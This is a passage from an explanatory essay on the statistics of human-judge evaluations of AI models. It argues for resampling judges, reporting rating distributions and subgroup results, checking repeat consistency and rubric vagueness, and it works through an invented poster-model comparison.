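| Individual rates vary around 60 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points | 0.015 | 0.065 |
| Six always prefer A and four never do | 0.015 | 0.155 |

In the last row, the 1,000 comparisons provide only ten separate pieces of information about judges. The share of all such judges who prefer A could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 88 percent. More comparisons by the same judges would barely help. In the middle row, doubling the number of comparisons reduces the standard error only from 0.065 to 0.064. Spreading the original 1,000 across twenty judges instead reduces it to 0.047.

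The larger figure applies only to conclusions about other judges. If the ten judges are a studio's entire design team and the studio only wants to know what they prefer, there is no wider population to generalize to.

This correction can change published results a great deal. *Two Emojis of Difference* compared 28 pairs of systems and found significant differences in 19 pairs when it treated the sentences as the sample, but in none when it treated the three annotators as the sample. With only three annotators, the second test could miss a real difference, so finding none doesn't show that the systems were equally good. But all three annotators favoured the same system in only five of the 28 pairs.

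*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found a similar pattern with stories. It compared reasoning models' stories with others in 18 combinations of models and criteria, with 140 judgments for each. Ten of the 18 results differed significantly from an even split when the researchers resampled only the pairs of stories, but only five did when they used a statistical model that allowed for differences among annotators as well as stories.

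### What a report should include

Researchers should report who the judges were, how they recruited them and whether the judges discussed the works before rating them. Bodington notes that the Paris judges reportedly talked to each other while scoring. Oliver and Vrinat gave identical scores to nine of the ten wines and differed by half a point on the other, so the panel may have had fewer than nine independent opinions. Researchers should also mention any judges whose ratings they dropped or gave less weight.

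A report should also give the number of judges who chose each rating, separately for each criterion. When refining advertising images in Hopkins and colleagues' design benchmark, Seedream 4.5 and Gemini 3 Image scored almost the same for following the prompt (4.00 and 4.03) but differed in visual appeal (3.90 and 2.97). A combined score would have shown that Seedream did better, but not that its advantage was in visual appeal. Results by stage also matter, because the leading model changed between stages in four of the five fields. Hopkins and colleagues say that no model led at all three stages in any field, but their table shows Gemini 3 Image doing so for brand images.

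Reporting results separately for each group of judges can reveal real differences between groups, but it can also suggest differences that don't exist. *Who and What?* (2026) reanalysed POPQUORN, a dataset of people's ratings of text. Non-binary annotators had given ratings about 0.23 points lower than men, and the difference looked highly significant (*p* = 0.0001). When the researchers allowed for differences between individual annotators, the estimate hardly changed, but its standard error more than tripled and *p* rose to 0.29, so a few severe annotators could have produced the gap. A report that compares groups should therefore include the number of people in each group and how much they vary.

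The report should also show how consistently each judge rated the same work when rating it more than once, and give separate agreement figures for works that judges mostly agreed about and works that divided them. If the study tests an automated judge, each group of works needs a matched human baseline.

Finally, researchers should recompute the ranking with the judges resampled:

1. Draw a new panel of the same size at random from the original judges. Some judges will appear more than once and others not at all.
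2. Keep all of each chosen judge's ratings together, and recalculate the result.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and report how often each model comes first and the range that contains the middle 95 percent of results.

This requires data that identifies which ratings came from the same person. Public datasets often leave this out, as *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) notes. *JudgmentBench* (2026) is a good example of how to present the results. It reports that judges preferred the higher-quality output in 66.9 percent of comparisons, with a 95 percent interval of 62.2 to 71.5 percent from resampling annotators. It also reports that leaving out any single annotator gives a figure between 66.1 and 67.5 percent, so the result, unlike the Paris ranking, doesn't depend on one person.

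### An example

Suppose a company wants to compare two models that design posters. Here is what the full report might contain, with invented results:

| What to report | Result |
|---|---|
| Judges | 20 professional designers, 12 in advertising and 8 in magazine publishing, who worked separately |
| Task | Each designer chose between posters by A and B for the same 40 briefs, without knowing which model made which |
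| Overall choices | A won 480 of 800 comparisons (60%) |
| Advertising designers | A won 384 of 480 (80%), and each designer chose A between 27 and 36 times |
| Magazine designers | A won 96 of 320 (30%), and each designer chose A between 6 and 18 times |
| Required text | Present on 34 of A's 40 posters and 38 of B's |
| Repeats | Each designer judged 10 pairs again three weeks later, and 170 of the 200 choices were the same (85%) |
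| Clear briefs (at least 16 designers chose the same poster) | 10 briefs, on which two designers agreed 73% of the time |
| Leaning briefs (13 to 15 did) | 14 briefs, 56% |
| Split briefs (12 or fewer did) | 16 briefs, 48% |
| Designers resampled | A came first in 96% of resamples, with a 95% interval of 49% to 71% for its win rate |

The designers also rated every poster for visual appeal:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
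|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 160 | 80 | 80 | 200 | 280 | 3.45 |
| Model B | 20 | 80 | 300 | 320 | 80 | 3.45 |

The two models have the same mean rating, although A won 60 percent of the comparisons. The counts show that A's posters got many more 5s and 1s, while most of B's got a 3 or a 4.

The repeats suggest that much of the disagreement is lasting. Across all the briefs, two designers chose the same poster 57 percent of the time, while a designer repeated their own choice 85 percent of the time.

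Much of the split is between advertising designers and magazine designers. Every advertising designer chose A more often than any magazine designer did, so one or two unusual people can't account for the gap. A's overall lead depends on the mix of designers. If fewer than 40 percent of the panel had worked in advertising, B would have won.

If the company treated all 800 comparisons as independent, it would report an interval of 57 to 63 percent and conclude that designers clearly prefer A. Resampling the designers gives an interval that just includes 50 percent. The company could still report the main result in one sentence: "Designers chose A in 60 percent of comparisons (95% interval 49 to 71), but advertising designers preferred A and magazine designers preferred B."

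### Can a small panel estimate a distribution?

Five designers are too few to estimate precisely how opinion divides among all designers or what their average rating would be. Publishing only the average makes this harder to see. Reporting that two designers gave a 1 and three gave a 5 makes no claim about other designers, and it lets readers see how little evidence there is.

Resampling works poorly with very small panels. Three judges can form only ten different resampled panels, so it is better to publish each judge's results. Resampling also can't show preferences that nobody on the panel holds. If all five designers prefer A, every resampled panel will be unanimous, although the share of all designers who prefer A could plausibly be as low as 48 percent.

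Larger panels may cost less than expected, because researchers can ask more people about fewer works. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated different ways to divide a fixed number of ratings between items and raters. For every dataset tested, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to tell two models apart on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible for the same budget.

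According to *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), researchers who only want to know whether a model matches the majority should usually add items, while those who want to measure the range of opinion should add raters.

The figure of 1,000 is probably too low for close comparisons. The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* treated ratings of different items as independent, although the same person usually rates many items. When the later study by Pandita and colleagues kept each rater's answers together, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500 in a dataset of comments rated for toxicity.

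That test also involved a large difference, because the researchers had randomly altered 30 percent of the worse model's responses. In a dataset of chatbot conversations, 5,000 ratings were enough to detect the difference in accuracy when 30 percent of responses were altered, but even 50,000 weren't enough when only 20 percent were. A measure that compared the full distributions of ratings needed only 2,500, so keeping the disagreement in the data can also make a test more sensitive.

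### Does a decision need one number?

If a company can use only one model, the right choice depends on its needs as well as the table of results. An advertising agency could reasonably pick A from the invented results, while a magazine could pick B. A company that works for both could weight the two groups by how many clients it has in each. None of these companies could work out its own answer if the report gave only the overall win rate.

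Reporting a single number still requires deciding what to count. A win rate gives a slight preference the same weight as a strong one. Suppose six of ten designers value A one point more than B, and the other four value it three points less. If they always choose what they prefer, A wins 60 percent of comparisons, but its average advantage is (6 × 1 − 4 × 3)/10, or −0.6 points. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) analyses this gap between win rates and average benefit. The average isn't automatically better, because it assumes that a point means the same to everyone. Bodington treats scores only as ordered categories, partly because a wine that scores 10 isn't necessarily twice as good as one that scores 5.

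Public leaderboards serve people with many different purposes, so their scores can't be tailored to each user. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) looks for "locally stable" rankings, which roughly means that no large group of users prefers some lower-ranked model to every model above it. Such a ranking is still a single list, but it protects minorities better than one based only on overall win rates.

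There is also a good argument for choosing one number in advance, because a report with many results gives a developer many chances to find one that favours its model. Two criteria, two groups of judges and three stages of work produce 12 comparisons. If the models are equally good and the tests are independent, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one comparison will be significant at the usual 5 percent level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends analysing all the models together and starting with one overall test, which limits false alarms.

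Researchers can get this protection without hiding the disagreement by naming a main result before collecting any ratings, then publishing the other results alongside it and labeling any unplanned comparisons as exploratory. Similarly, He et al. recommend reporting Human-Ceiling Agreement, their single score for automated judges, together with the results for each stratum.

### Are repeats worth the cost?

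Repeats seem wasteful because they use up ratings that could have covered new work. In the invented study, the repeats added 200 choices to the original 800, a quarter more work for each designer.

Using those 200 choices on ten new briefs would have reduced the standard error of A's win rate only from 5.89 to 5.85 percentage points, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between designers. The repeats provide the only direct evidence of whether those differences last. A company with a fixed budget could use 30 briefs and repeat ten of them, which also takes 40 choices per designer.

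Recruiting more designers would improve precision more than either option. If a study can't do both, the priority depends on its purpose. A company that only needs to know which model more designers prefer can skip the repeats, but one that wants to build a personalised judge needs them. A study without repeats should report its disagreement as unexplained rather than attribute it to taste.

### Could the rubric be to blame?

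Researchers could use the idea of legitimate disagreement to excuse a badly written rubric. If the instructions ask for "quality" without defining it, judges may differ because they are answering different questions. Bodington reports that wine judges who compared notes after a tasting found they had scored different things. One had scored how typical the wine was of its style, another its quality, and another had asked "did I like it?" Some had also considered what they thought the wine sold for. Adding up their scores combines answers to several questions, and no statistical method can separate them afterwards.

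Guerdan and colleagues distinguish two faults in a task that can make judges disagree. A task is ambiguous if judges lack context, such as who a poster is for. It is vague if the instructions don't fully define the quality being rated. Researchers can fix ambiguity by giving judges the poster's brief, and vagueness by saying what counts as "usable" and giving examples.

They can then test whether the rubric caused the disagreement. Half of the designers, chosen at random, rate a new set of posters with the old instructions, and the other half rate the same posters with the revised ones. If the second half agree with each other much more closely, the old wording probably caused some of the disagreement. If agreement stays the same, that explanation becomes less likely, although the revision may have missed the real problem. Judges' written reasons may also show that two people understood a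 criterion differently.

When judges disagree about something anyone can check, a report shouldn't present the result as a difference in taste. If designers differ over whether a poster includes the required text, the likely causes are poor instructions or carelessness.

But a more detailed rubric isn't always better. In *JudgmentBench*, judges scored outputs of different quality on individual criteria, and about three quarters of the comparisons on positive criteria were ties. Judges can agree on many narrow questions that don't reveal which work is better. Researchers who revise a rubric should check both whether agreement has risen and whether the rubric still separates good work from bad.

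### When is an average the right summary?

The mean works well when judges differ mainly because of occasion noise. If a designer's repeated ratings vary about as much as ratings from different designers, there is little lasting disagreement to report. The mean is also a fair description when most ratings cluster around it, as with Model B's posters.

An average rating can be the right summary even when tastes differ, if the purpose is to estimate shared taste. *PainterBench* (2026), which tests AI models' ability to draw, plans to average people's ratings of creativity. In an earlier collection of rated drawings, two people's ratings of the same drawing correlated at only 0.39, but the average of eight ratings had a reliability of 0.84, which makes it a good measure for comparing drawings.

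An average is also appropriate when gains for some people can make up for losses to others. A city choosing one poster for all its bus shelters might reasonably pick the one with the highest mean rating among residents, although it may also want to avoid one that many people hate. A publisher choosing a novel has a different problem, because readers who dislike the book don't have to buy it. If readers buy only novels they would rate 5, a novel rated 1, 1, 5 and 5 will sell to half of them, while one rated 3 by everyone won't sell at all.
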